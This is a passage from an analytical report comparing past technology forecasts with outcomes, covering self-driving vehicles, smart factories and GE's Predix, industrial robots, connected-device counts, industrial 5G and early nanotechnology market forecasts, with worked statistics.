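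Trucks are further behind, even though motorways look simpler than city streets. A loaded truck at full speed needs a long distance to stop, so its software has to recognise a hazard much earlier than a car's does. In December 2021 the start-up TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles across Arizona with nobody on board, but two years later it was closing its American business. Aurora started regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the company that built the truck. By early 2026 its trucks had covered about 250,000 miles without a driver, about as far as two or three long-haul truckers drive in a year.

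In January 2019 Daimler made one of the period's more cautious forecasts, saying it would bring level 4 trucks to the road within a decade. It still has until 2029.

### Rare situations

A car that handles ordinary traffic well can still be years from working without a driver, because there are so many kinds of unusual events. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each happens once in 10 million miles on average. The car would then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is less than many people drive in a year. After 10 million miles of testing, there is a 37% chance (e^(−1)) that the car has never encountered a particular kind. About 370 of the 1,000 would therefore still be new to it, and it would encounter one of those about every 27,000 miles.

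When Ford made its promise in 2016, it was expanding its test fleet to about 30 cars. If each had driven 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would not have encountered 86% of these events in its first year. Test drives could therefore go smoothly for days at a time and make the product look nearly finished. Engineers solve the common situations first, and visitors to a demonstration see almost nothing else, so this kind of progress is easy to misread.

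A rare event can disrupt a whole fleet of self-driving cars, as a large power cut in San Francisco showed in December 2025. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement that Brooks quotes. But the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars blocked junctions while they waited.

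GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company, reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times during a power cut. People had to clear about 60 of them from the road by hand, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times. One helper can normally look after many cars because they rarely need help at the same moment, but in a power cut many can need it at once.

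In May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled vehicles. That month it also withdrew its cars from freeways after several safety incidents. Police in Austin have described self-driving cars that failed to stop for school buses or to recognise funeral processions. Human drivers make these mistakes too, but they can usually understand a police officer's shouted instructions.

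### How many miles would prove safety?

Fatal crashes are so infrequent that carmakers would have difficulty establishing a self-driving car's safety statistically, even if the car had already encountered every rare event. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.26 people per 100 million miles driven in 2023.

Suppose deaths occur at random at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then

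P(0) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate per mile, r, is the rate at which the chance of no deaths over that distance would be 5%. That requires rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. To bring the bound down to the human rate of 0.0000000126 deaths per mile, the fleet must drive 3 / 0.0000000126, or about 238 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about eleven years to cover that distance.

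| What the company wants to show | Deaths along the way | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more dangerous than human drivers | 0 | 238 million |
| No more dangerous than human drivers | 1 | 376 million |
| At most half as dangerous | 0 | 476 million |
| Safer than human drivers, when its true rate is 20% lower | About 43 | 4.3 billion |

The 20% improvement in the last row would save thousands of lives a year if every car had it, but a company would need to drive billions of miles to have even about an even chance of demonstrating it clearly. Strictly speaking, the company would also have to start counting again after each major software update, because the earlier miles were driven by different software.

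Injuries are about 60 times as common as deaths, so companies can measure injury rates much sooner than death rates. Waymo compared its first 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. It found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80% fewer with any injury. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the estimates for human drivers involve some guesswork because people don't report every minor crash, but these limitations probably don't account for such large differences.

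The same 127 million miles are too few to establish much about deaths. Human drivers would have been involved in crashes that killed one or two people over that distance. At least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo, though in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo. With two deaths, the upper bound on the rate is 6.3 deaths per 127 million miles, about four times the human average.

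Tesla says on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries. No injuries in 3.3 million miles implies, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 91 per 100 million miles, compared with a national rate of about 75 for human drivers. An average human driver would have roughly a one in twelve chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so Tesla's claim is encouraging but doesn't yet show that its cars are safer.

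These calculations explain why nobody could have proved by 2021 that a robotaxi was less deadly than a human driver, but they explain less well why there were so few robotaxis. No American regulator demanded such proof, and Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017. The companies kept drivers in their cars mainly because the cars still needed them.

Statistics mattered more in deciding how fast to expand, because a company that cannot measure its risk in advance may discover it through a single crash. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. GM suspended the service within weeks and closed it the following year.

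## Smart factories

A factory looked easier for software to control than a public road because the owner decides who comes in, the machines stay in one place, and the same job repeats thousands of times a day. Consultancies and manufacturers expected quick results, and some published numerical forecasts.

### What a smart factory was meant to do

In a conventional automated factory, each machine follows its own program, and people pass information between machines. A smart factory would connect the machines. For example, a sensor on a conveyor belt's motor would record vibration and temperature and send the readings to a plant-wide database. A model trained on earlier breakdowns would detect the pattern that usually comes before a bearing fails and warn staff in time to replace the bearing at the weekend. This is called predictive maintenance. In the more ambitious version, the software would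 also move orders to another line and adjust the speed of the machines without human approval.

Consultants called the last step a "closed loop", and many also expected 5G to carry the data. PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, used "Industry 4.0" more broadly, to include links with suppliers and customers. Neither idea has a minimum requirement, so companies could call a plant smart whether it had sensors on three machines or did its own scheduling.

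### Two forecasts

For *Industry 4.0* (2016), PwC surveyed more than 2,000 senior executives at industrial companies in 26 countries from November 2015 to January 2016. Of these, 33% rated their company as highly digitised, and 72% expected it to be highly digitised in five years. On a logistic curve, that forecast implies a steepness k of about 0.33, almost the same rate as managers forecast for AI a year later.

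PwC scaled up the executives' answers to nine industries worldwide. Companies planned to invest $907 billion a year, or about 5% of their revenue. They expected this to save $421 billion and add $493 billion in revenue each year. 55% expected their investment to pay for itself within two years.

These figures are consistent only if each year's savings are permanent and add to those of the year before. An investment of $907 billion would then save $421 billion in every later year and pay for itself in a little over two years, or sooner with the profit on extra sales. If total savings stayed at $421 billion a year, companies would spend more than twice what they saved, and would only just break even if every dollar of the extra revenue were profit.

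Most respondents were chief digital officers or other executives in charge of Industry 4.0 at their company, so they were predicting the success of their own programmes. They also decided for themselves what "highly digitised" meant, which makes the 72% impossible to check strictly.

For *Smart Factories* (2017), the French consultancy Capgemini surveyed about 1,000 executives in eight countries in February and March 2017, all at manufacturers with revenue of more than $1 billion. The executives expected 21% of plants to be smart within five years, and productivity in those plants to rise by 27%. *Smart Factories to add $500 BN to the global economy*, a press release from Capgemini's subsidiary Sogeti, gives the date for the 21% forecast as the end of 2022.

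Capgemini multiplied the two figures to get a gain of 5.7% for manufacturing as a whole. Manufacturers in the eight countries added $8.83 trillion a year to the economy, so the gain would be worth about $500 billion a year. An optimistic version, in which 60% of plants became smart, gave almost $1.5 trillion. Both estimates assume that manufacturers turn all the higher productivity into extra output and find buyers for it.

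### Capgemini's follow-up

Capgemini's *Smart factories @ scale* (2019) found that 68% of manufacturers surveyed had a smart-factory programme, up from 43% in 2017. Companies with a programme had made 30% of their factories smart. If the other companies had no smart factories and were of similar size, the share for all manufacturers was about 20%.

| | Forecast in 2017 for the end of 2022 | Position in spring 2019 |
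|---|---|---|
| Share of factories that are smart | 21% | About 20% |
| Productivity gain in a smart factory | 27% | 12–13% |
| Gain across all manufacturing | 5.7% | About 2.5% |

By the executives' own count, adoption was therefore more than three years ahead of schedule. The gains were less than half of the forecast and about a third of the companies' latest targets of 34–36%. Some programmes were new and may have improved later, but there is no sign that experience was raising the gains, since respondents in 2017 had reported averages of 17–20% in most industries. Only 14% of companies called their programme a success, the same share that had been satisfied in 2017.

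The factories also made limited use of smart technology. No technology that Capgemini asked about was used on more than 40% of production lines, and sensor networks, data analysis and AI were each used on about a third or less. A manager at Volvo Cars complained that the company couldn't buy a platform and start using it right away, because every product needed a lot of customisation first.

Capgemini nevertheless raised its forecast in *Smart factories set to boost global economy by $1.5 trillion by 2023* (2019), making its old optimistic estimate the new minimum. It assumed that another 37% of factories would become smart and that each would gain 28%, close to what companies were aiming for. If those factories gained only the 12.5% that existing smart factories had achieved, they would add about $460 billion, slightly less than the original forecast.

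Other surveys from the period suggest that Capgemini's respondents overstated their progress. In a survey conducted with an American manufacturers' association, Deloitte (2019) found that 51% of manufacturers had some kind of smart-factory programme but only 3% had fully adopted the idea. Deloitte also cites another survey, in which 5% of American manufacturers had completely converted at least one factory and 65% reported no progress.

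### General Electric and Predix

General Electric (GE) made jet engines, turbines, locomotives and medical scanners, and it wanted to sell the software that would connect them. In 2011 its chief executive, Jeff Immelt, hired Bill Ruh from Cisco to lead the effort. Ruh's team built Predix, which GE described as a cloud-based operating system for industrial machines. Customers would send it data from their equipment, and applications would use the data to predict faults and cut running costs. Outside developers would write applications too, much as they do for phones.

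In September 2015 GE (2015) forecast that its revenue from software and related services would grow about 25% a year, from $5 billion that year to more than $15 billion by 2020, and that 20,000 developers would be using Predix within a year. It also offered other manufacturers its "Brilliant Factory" system, which it said had reduced unplanned stoppages in its own plants by 10–20%.

In the announcement, GE described Predix as already available to customers, but it later told Fortune (2016) that it had not introduced the current version to them until February 2016. GE therefore set its five-year target with little evidence of what customers would buy.

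*GE shifts strategy, financial targets for digital business after missteps*, a Reuters investigation carried by Fox Business in 2017, explains much of what went wrong. GE had spent more than $4 billion over six years. It had planned to build its own data centres but gave up when it saw how much Amazon and Microsoft were spending on theirs. Its existing programs for monitoring machines were written in many programming languages, and engineers had to convert them to run on Predix. Installations took longer than expected, the software had bugs, and some applications lacked features that customers wanted. GE paused in May and June 2017 to fix the problems.

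Even without bugs, GE's software might have struggled, because industrial customers wanted software that fitted their own equipment. Stewart & Stevenson, which makes pumps for oil and gas wells, met GE in 2015 and decided that GE couldn't meet its customers' needs. It ran a trial with Flutura, a firm of about 100 people that wrote custom programs. The Conversation concluded that GE had foreseen competition from software companies and industrial specialists but struggled to match their expertise.

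In 2017 GE also stopped counting $3 billion of hardware for gas power plants as digital revenue, which lowered its 2020 target to $12 billion. Orders in the first half of 2017 were $2.3 billion, up 24%. If they had kept growing at that rate, they would have reached roughly $9 billion in 2020.

By the summer of 2018 GE was looking for a buyer for Predix and perhaps the whole digital division, according to Robotics and Automation News (2018). That December GE announced plans to move the business into a separate company with $1.2 billion in annual software revenue, a tenth of the revised target. It never completed that plan, and when GE split into three companies, most of the software went to the energy company, GE Vernova, which still sells fault-prediction software to power plants. In 2025 GE Vernova agreed to sell its factory software to an investment firm for about $600 million.

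Predix failed as a platform for all of industry, but predicting faults in turbines turned out to be a real business. GE had an advantage with turbines that it didn't have with other companies' pumps, because it had built many of the turbines and had years of data on how they fail.

### Robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade association, counts the industrial robots that factories install each year. It also publishes forecasts, which are much easier to check than forecasts about smart factories.

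| Forecast made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.05 million robots in use at the end of 2020 | About 3.01 million |
| 2018 | Over 600,000 installed in 2021 | About 517,000; the total first passed 600,000 in 2025 |
| 2019 | 421,000 installed in 2019 | 381,000 |
| 2019 | About 590,000 installed in 2022 | About 553,000 |

The 2018 forecast is from IFR's *World Robotics 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018). The last row follows from the 12% annual growth that Müller predicted for 2020 to 2022 in *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan*. All four forecasts were too high, but none by more than about 15%. The forecast for 2021 was made three years ahead and has a slippage of four years, which makes it sound far worse than it was, because installations came close to the forecast in 2021 and then levelled off just below it.

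The pandemic explains some of the shortfall in 2021, but not the one in 2019, when factories installed 10% fewer robots than the federation had predicted that same year.

These forecasts were more accurate than the executives' partly because they concerned purchases of a familiar product over two or three years. Robot makers know how many orders they have, and robots are easy to count. By the end of 2025 factories were using 5 million robots, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

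Between 2017 and 2025, the number of robots installed in factories each year rose from 381,000 to about 600,000. Almost all the growth was in China, where installations rose from 138,000 to 354,000. Elsewhere they hardly changed, going from 243,000 to roughly 246,000. In 2025 they rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports an 11% fall in the European Union. Deloitte had expected smart factories to spread faster from 2025, but robot installations outside China show no sign of that yet.

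Robot installations in China are growing across industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that carmakers there installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms 44% more. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the total. The IFR credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that China still has only 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, compared with 449 in Germany, so it has plenty of room to install more.

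Robots are only a rough measure of smart factories, however. Carmakers have used them since the 1960s, and a robot can weld the same seam for ten years without sharing data with anything.

### Leading plants

Some factories have done roughly what the forecasts described. Capgemini's 2017 report mentions a Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, where machines and computers handled 75% of the production process on their own. The plant made 12 million products a year with about 12 defects per million. An ABB plant in Beijing had cut its average delivery time from eight days to two.

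The World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey have collected such cases since 2018 in their Global Lighthouse Network. Factories apply to join, and outside experts review the evidence before the Forum admits them. By 2025 it had admitted about 200 factories, and many of them had raised output per worker by well over 10%.

These results show that the technology can work, but not that an average factory would get the same benefit. The companies chose their best sites, which often already had good managers and clean data, and they had no reason to apply with failed projects. The selected sites are also a small share of all factories, of which the United States alone has more than 200,000. Capgemini's list of showcase plants also included Adidas's Speedfactory in Germany, which used robots and 3D printing to make shoes close to European customers. Adidas closed it and a sister plant in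 Atlanta within about three years of the report.

### Adoption and productivity

Official surveys show little sign of a transformation in ordinary factories. US Census Bureau figures show no rapid spread of AI in factories between 2017 and 2025, although the bureau's questions changed too much for an exact comparison. In the European Union, about 7% of enterprises with at least ten staff used robots in 2018, and the share was much the same in 2020 and 2022. Factories kept buying robots throughout, so most of the new ones probably went to firms that already had some.

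Productivity growth has been weak too. Immelt said in 2015 that industrial productivity had grown by 4% a year between 1990 and 2010 but by only 1% a year since, and he presented Predix as part of the solution. PwC's respondents expected efficiency to rise by 4.1% a year until 2020. American manufacturers produced about as much per hour worked in 2025 as they had in 2015. In the European Union, output per hour rose by roughly 1% a year.

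This is strong evidence against the forecasts of large gains across manufacturing, but weaker evidence against the technology. If a fifth of factories became 12.5% more productive over five years, as Capgemini's 2019 figures suggest, overall manufacturing productivity would rise by only 0.5% a year. Economists could easily miss a gain that small.

Other factors also lowered the figures. Manufacturers tend to keep skilled staff when orders fall, so output per hour drops even if the machines work just as well. European factories faced much higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the pandemic interrupted supplies worldwide. In the United States, much of the rapid growth before 2010 came from computers and chips, whose quality improved so fast that statisticians recorded huge increases in output. That effect later faded for reasons unrelated to smart factories. Some factories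 also lose output at first while they adapt to AI.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to claim that smart factories helped in ways the productivity figures don't show. Productivity might have fallen without them, or it might have been the same. A better test would compare plants that adopted the technology with similar plants that did not, over several years, and would include failed projects.

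## Connected devices and industrial 5G

A smart factory has to get data out of its machines, which requires connecting them. Companies that sell network equipment forecast that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020, and that 5G would change how factories, ports and warehouses worked in the early 2020s. The 50 billion forecast dates from 2010, earlier than the other forecasts covered here, but people still quoted it widely in 2016, after the forecasters themselves had lowered their numbers.

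### How Ericsson and Cisco reached 50 billion

Three months after becoming chief executive of Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, Hans Vestberg told Fortune, "Our vision is that by 2020 we will have 50 billion connected devices" (Mehta, 2010, *Ericsson CEO*). He imagined radios in everything from pacemakers to cash registers. In the same interview he gave his own version of Amara's law, saying that people overestimate what technology will change in two to three years and underestimate what it will change in ten.

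In February 2011 Ericsson said the number of connected devices might even exceed 50 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011). Ericsson's white paper *More than 50 billion connected devices* gave some of the arithmetic. By 2020 there would be 3 billion people with money to spend on such devices, 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters. People in rich markets would typically own 5 to 10 devices each. Even if all 3 billion people lived in rich markets, the total would be between 19.5 and 34.5 billion. Ericsson gave no breakdown of the other 15 billion or more devices needed to reach 50 billion.

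Cisco published the same forecast that April. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, started with an estimate of 500 million connected devices in 2003 and a finding by researchers in China that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. Seventeen years of growth at that rate gives

0.5 × 2^(17/5.32) ≈ 4.6 billion devices in 2020,

which is less than a tenth of the forecast. The same rule gives 1.2 billion for 2010, but Evans put the number for that year at 12.5 billion and credited smartphones and tablets with the growth. People had bought perhaps a billion of those by then, so they can't explain a gap of 11 billion. Starting from 12.5 billion, the doubling rule gives 46 billion in 2020, so the forecast depended almost entirely on the estimate for 2010. Cisco had already been wrong about that year once. Cisco's *Top 25 Predictions* (2009) included 35 billion connected devices by 2010,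 nearly three times what Evans counted.

### How far off the forecasts were

Forecasters cut the number over the next few years. ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) gave an early lower forecast. By 2016 Evans expected 30 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016), which also collected forecasts from the market research firms IHS Markit, Gartner and IDC. Telecompetitor's *3.4 Device Connections Per Person Worldwide 2020* reported that Cisco had lowered its forecast to 3.4 devices per person, or about 26 billion in all.

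*State of the IoT 2020* (2020), by the German research firm IoT Analytics, put the number of connected devices at 21.7 billion for the end of 2020. Of these, 11.7 billion were Internet of Things devices, such as connected cars, meters and speakers, and 10 billion were phones and computers.

| Forecast for 2020 | Made in | Phones and computers included? | Forecast | Count | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
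| Ericsson and Cisco | 2010–2011 | Yes | 50 billion | 21.7 billion | 130% |
| ABI Research | 2014 | Yes, if wireless | 40.9 billion | At most 21.7 billion | At least 88% |
| IHS Markit | 2016 | Yes | 30.7 billion | 21.7 billion | 41% |
| Gartner | 2016 | No | 20.8 billion | 11.7 billion | 78% |
| IDC | 2016 | No | 28.1 billion | 11.7 billion | 140% |

IDC was forecasting only four years ahead, yet it missed by about as large a proportion as Ericsson's ten-year forecast of 50 billion devices. Part of the reason is that Ericsson's total included phones and computers, which made it more accurate because they already existed in large numbers and analysts could predict their sales fairly well. Ericsson's forecast implied about 40 billion devices of other kinds, 3.4 times as many as there turned out to be.

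The Gartner and IDC forecasts both required growth of about a third a year. That was plausible at the time, because Gartner (2017) put growth for that year at 31%. Growth later slowed, and from 2020 to 2025 the number of Internet of Things devices rose by 12–13% a year.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, with one exception. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion Internet of Things devices for 2025, which was 2% above its eventual count of 21.1 billion. But in 2020 it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, citing China, smart homes and new low-power networks, and that was 46% too high. The company's review of its record, reproduced in IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), mentions the 2018 forecast but not the 2020 one. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT Connections Forecast* (2020), from the research arm of the mobile operators' association, lowered its forecast for 2025 during the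 pandemic, from 24.6 to 24.0 billion, which was still about 14% above IoT Analytics' count.

The world will probably reach 50 billion connected devices around 2030. IoT Analytics expects 39 billion Internet of Things devices in that year, and Ericsson's latest forecast implies about 41 billion. Adding 10 billion phones and computers brings both totals close to 50 billion. The original forecast, which looked ten years ahead, would then have come true ten years late. If phones and computers are not counted, the world would reach 50 billion between 2032 and 2035.

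IBM forecast a trillion connected devices by 2015, and executives surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected a trillion sensors by 2025.

### Why the counts differ

In January 2020 Eseye, a company that sells connections for devices, announced that the true number of connected devices was about 9 billion. When Rogerson (2020) asked Ericsson about this figure for *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?*, Stephen Carson, a marketing manager there, replied that it covered only mobile subscriptions, of which there were 8.7 billion. Adding 1.7 billion machines on mobile networks and 12.5 billion devices connected in other ways brought the total to nearly 23 billion.

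If Carson was right about what Eseye counted, its 9 billion devices were mostly phones, which IoT Analytics excluded from its 11.7 billion. In that case, the two figures describe almost entirely different devices and are not rival estimates of one quantity.

The range is just as wide for 2025. Ericsson (2026) counted 22.3 billion Internet of Things connections that year. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, put the number at just over 4 billion. That is close to the 4.5 billion mobile-network connections in Ericsson's total, so Saunders probably left out devices on Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other short-range links.

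All of these figures are estimates. Analysts usually add up several years of sales, subtract an allowance for discarded devices, and guess how many of the rest are online. One analyst told IEEE Spectrum that owners switch on the connection in about 90% of communications devices, but perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars. A difference of a billion or two between estimates therefore means little, but the gap between 22 billion and 50 billion is too large for any plausible error to explain.

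### Vision or forecast?

Carson also told Rogerson that the 50 billion had been a vision, not a prediction, and that Ericsson only began making real predictions in 2015. Vestberg had used the word "vision", but Ericsson also published supporting numbers and told customers that the target might be exceeded, which invited them to plan around it. Ericsson was also selling the equipment that many devices would need.

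Carson blamed the miss on the assumption that nearly everyone would have about ten devices, which had proved true in many rich countries but not in Africa. His explanation doesn't quite match the white paper, which assumed 3 billion well-equipped customers in a world of nearly 8 billion people.

The predictions from 2015 were more accurate, as Carson claimed, though calling them "basically right" is generous. Ericsson (2015) forecast 28 billion connected devices by 2021, including more than 15 billion machines and consumer electronics devices. IoT Analytics later counted 12.3 billion Internet of Things devices for 2021, so Ericsson's forecast for that group was about a fifth too high. Its forecast of 1.5 billion machines connected directly to mobile networks was too low, as the number passed 2 billion.

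That last forecast was far below the original vision, which included about 20 billion machines on mobile networks, according to Hunn, in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*. Ericsson had since accepted that most devices would connect to a nearby Wi-Fi or Bluetooth gateway, which needs no mobile subscription. Many mobile operators hoped to earn about a dollar a month from each device, and Hunn calculated that 20 billion devices would have brought in $240 billion a year at that rate. In 2024 operators earned $18.4 billion from 4.1 billion devices, or about 37 cents a month each.

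### What 5G was meant to do

The engineers who designed 5G had three kinds of use in mind.

- **Fast data**, mainly for phones and home broadband.
- **Very short and reliable delays**, for controlling machines. The target was to deliver a small message within one millisecond 99.999% of the time.
- **Masses of sensors**, up to a million in a square kilometre, each cheap and able to run for years on a battery.

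In a factory, reliability matters more than average delay. Someone watching a video would never notice whether 99.9% or 99.999% of messages arrived on time, but a run of late messages can make a robot stop for safety. If a controller sends a robot 100 messages a second, or 8.64 million a day, 8,640 are late every day at 99.9% reliability and only about 86 at 99.999%.

The version of the 5G standard that phone makers and operators used in 2019 mainly provided fast data. The international standards group 3GPP added most of the functions for industrial control in Release 16, which it finished in mid-2020, and a simpler type of device for sensors and cameras in Release 17, two years later. Chip and equipment makers then had to build products that used these additions. Some time after Release 16 was finished, the analyst Leo Gergs said that no industrial devices supporting it were available yet,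 according to RCR Wireless' *Devices, interoperability are key to private 5G adoption by manufacturers*.

Industrial users also needed a new network core, the computers that identify users and route their traffic. Most operators launched 5G by attaching new antennas to their existing 4G core. This was quick and made phones faster, but it ruled out "network slicing", which needs a "standalone" core built for 5G. Slicing lets an operator reserve part of its network for one customer and guarantee the performance. By November 2026 almost 100 of the 390 operators with 5G had launched a standalone core, according to Ericsson (2026). A year earlier 33 operators were selling services based on slicing, which IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Highlights of Ericsson’s Mobility Report* (2025) described as finally gaining traction after many years of hype.

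Ericsson has twice lowered its forecast for standalone 5G. Ericsson (2025) expected 4.1 billion subscriptions by the end of 2031. Seven months later the company expected 3.9 billion, and it now expects 3.8 billion by the end of 2032.

### Phones beat the forecasts

Consumers took up 5G faster than the industry had expected.

| Forecast | Made in | 5G subscriptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson | November 2017 | 1 billion by 2023 | About 1.6 billion |
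| GSMA, quoted by Deloitte | By early 2019 | 1.2 billion in 2025 | 2.9 billion |
| Ericsson | June 2019 | 1.9 billion by the end of 2024 | About 2.3 billion |
| Ericsson | June 2021 | 3.5 billion in 2026 | Over 3.4 billion by September |

5G reached its first billion around the end of 2022, about a year earlier than Ericsson (2017) had forecast. Ericsson (2019) raised its forecast for 2024 by 400 million, but it was still too low. The GSMA's forecast was the furthest off. It predicted that 5G would have a 14% share in 2025, but the actual share was about a third, and 5G reached 1.2 billion more than two years early. Only the forecast in Ericsson (2021), made when 5G was already on sale in many countries, looks likely to be almost exact.

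Ericsson both makes these forecasts and supplies most of the figures used to check them, but those figures would have to be wrong by more than half for the GSMA's forecast to have been right. A better reason for caution is that subscriptions measure adoption, not impact. Ericsson counts a subscription whenever a customer connects a 5G device to a 5G network, whether or not the customer notices any benefit.

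### Private networks

Forecasts about industry were vaguer. Ericsson (2017) gave the example of technicians repairing factory machines with instructions overlaid on their view, and Deloitte gave an open-ended date for uses that need very short delays. Neither forecast how many factories would use 5G. The closest thing to a measure of adoption is the number of private networks, which are mobile networks built for a single company or site.

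In *5G Private Networks* (2026), the Global mobile Suppliers Association (GSA), a trade body for equipment makers, lists 2,031 organisations in 88 countries that were deploying a private network worth more than €100,000 as of 22 September 2026. They include 146 mining companies, 171 educational and research bodies, and 387 manufacturers, a tiny fraction of the world's manufacturers.

Many of these networks are not 5G. TelecomLead's *Global Private Mobile Network Market Surges with 1,846 Customers* (2025) reports that 876 (47%) of the customers GSA knew of in mid-2025 were using 5G and 1,293 were using 4G. Some used both. Research customers may also be testing the technology more than relying on it.

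Growth has slowed as well. GSA's *2,003 organisations worldwide now deploying one or more private mobile networks* (2026) reports average growth of 37% a year since 2019, which implies roughly 300 customers in that year. But in the year to the end of March 2026, the total rose by 13%, from 1,772 to 2,003. By late September it had risen by only 28 more.

GSA's count could be too high or too low. Its members supply about three quarters of the entries confidentially, so outsiders cannot check them. It counts each customer once, though one customer may have networks at dozens of sites. It also seems to miss most networks in China, where the industry ministry reported more than 50,000 "virtual" private 5G networks by the end of 2024. Most of these are reserved portions of a public operator's network, which cost far less than a separate network and may be much less capable. Counting them all would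 make industrial 5G look common in China, though still rare elsewhere.

Marcus (2026), in *GSA’s Latest Private Wireless Market Tracker Notes 5G Acceleration*, concludes that private networks are now well established but relevant only to certain kinds of business. That is a reasonable reading of the numbers, and it describes far less change than forecasters predicted.

### Why industry was slower

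Most people got 5G without deciding to, because their replacement phone happened to support it and the operator had put up the antennas. If people replace their phones every four years, nearly everyone can have a 5G phone five years after shops stop selling other kinds. A factory that keeps its machines for 20 years will have replaced only a quarter of them after five years, and hardly any new machines came with 5G. A technology can therefore be ahead of schedule among consumers while it is behind schedule in industry, and phone sales in 2021 gave forecasters very little information about factories.

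Suitable devices were scarce and expensive. In a survey described by RCR Wireless, manufacturers named the lack of devices, unfinished standards and access to radio frequencies as their main obstacles. The shortage is most obvious for cheap sensors. Ericsson expects 5G chips designed for such sensors to reach their full commercial potential only from 2028, nine years after the first large 5G launches. Modules with these chips will have to cost a few dollars to compete with their 4G equivalents, which already sell at that price.

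Governments decide which frequencies companies can use. Germany set some aside for companies' own networks in 2019, but in many countries a factory still has to go through a mobile operator. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *GSA global private mobile networks exceed 2000 worldwide* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the number of private networks in a country and the availability of dedicated frequencies there. Part of this correlation may exist because rich countries have more of both.

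A factory that has devices and frequencies must still make the network work with its existing machines. *Software-based 5G Industrial Wireless Private Networks*, a 2026 technical note by Geng, Montgomery and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, examines this problem. It covers private 5G that runs largely as software on ordinary computers, which is cheaper than specialised equipment. The researchers used their own test networks and interviewed people in industry. They found that the computers' limits could hold back performance, and that the networks were complicated to set up and manage and hard to match to the requirements of industrial communication. Performance was also difficult to measure in a harsh industrial environment, so a buyer may struggle to establish whether a network meets the 99.999% target. Unlike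 most people who publish on the subject, the researchers have nothing to sell, and they consider 5G an excellent fit for Industry 4.0 in principle.

Reports from the industry describe better results. CCS Insight's *Private 5G Networks*, which promotes a survey of customers, calls the market "still in its infancy" but reports "transformative productivity gains" at companies that invested. Like the showcase factories, these companies are a selected group, which bought networks because they expected them to be suitable.

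Many factories also had connections that already worked well enough. A fixed machine can use a cable, which is more reliable than any radio. Tablets, scanners and sensors can use Wi-Fi, which staff already know how to run and which operates on frequencies open to anyone for free. Wi-Fi connects 32% of the world's Internet of Things devices, and mobile networks of all generations connect 22%. Wi-Fi is weaker over large outdoor areas and when a vehicle moves quickly between access points, which probably explains why mining companies are so prominent in GSA's list. A workshop with forty machines under one roof usually has no good reason to pay for its own mobile network, unlike a mine with driverless trucks spread over several kilometres.

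## Nanotechnology

Forecasts of the size of the nanotechnology market in 2015 ranged from $26 billion to almost $3 trillion, a wider spread than in the counts of connected devices. The best-known forecast is older than the others covered here. It dates from about 2000, but American officials were still quoting trillion-dollar totals ten years later.

### From $1 trillion to $3 trillion

In 2000 the US government announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates nanotechnology research across federal agencies. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (Roco, 2001) set out what the initiative's supporters expected. Roco, who advised the National Science Foundation on nanotechnology, drew on information from industry to estimate that it would affect about $1 trillion of products in 10 to 15 years. In business plans and funding applications, this estimate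 soon became a "$1 trillion market by 2015".

In October 2004 the market research firm Lux Research forecast that sales of products with "emerging" nanotechnology, such as new kinds of nanoparticles, would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. It expected nanotechnology to be in every computer, 23% of drugs and 21% of cars by then. Lux classed processes that had produced tiny structures for decades, including ordinary chipmaking, as "established" instead. Products with emerging nanotechnology earned less than $13 billion in 2004, so sales would have to grow by about 70% a year for ten years. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an official review of the US programme, describes the forecast but says the reviewers could not verify its basis.

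| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 2000–2001 | $1 trillion by 2015 | Products "affected" by nanotechnology |
| Lux Research | 2004 | $2.6 trillion in 2014 | Whole products containing emerging nanotechnology |
| Cientifica | 2007 | $2.95 trillion in 2015 | Whole products, including semiconductors |
| BCC Research | 2010 | $26 billion in 2015 | Nanomaterials, tools and devices |

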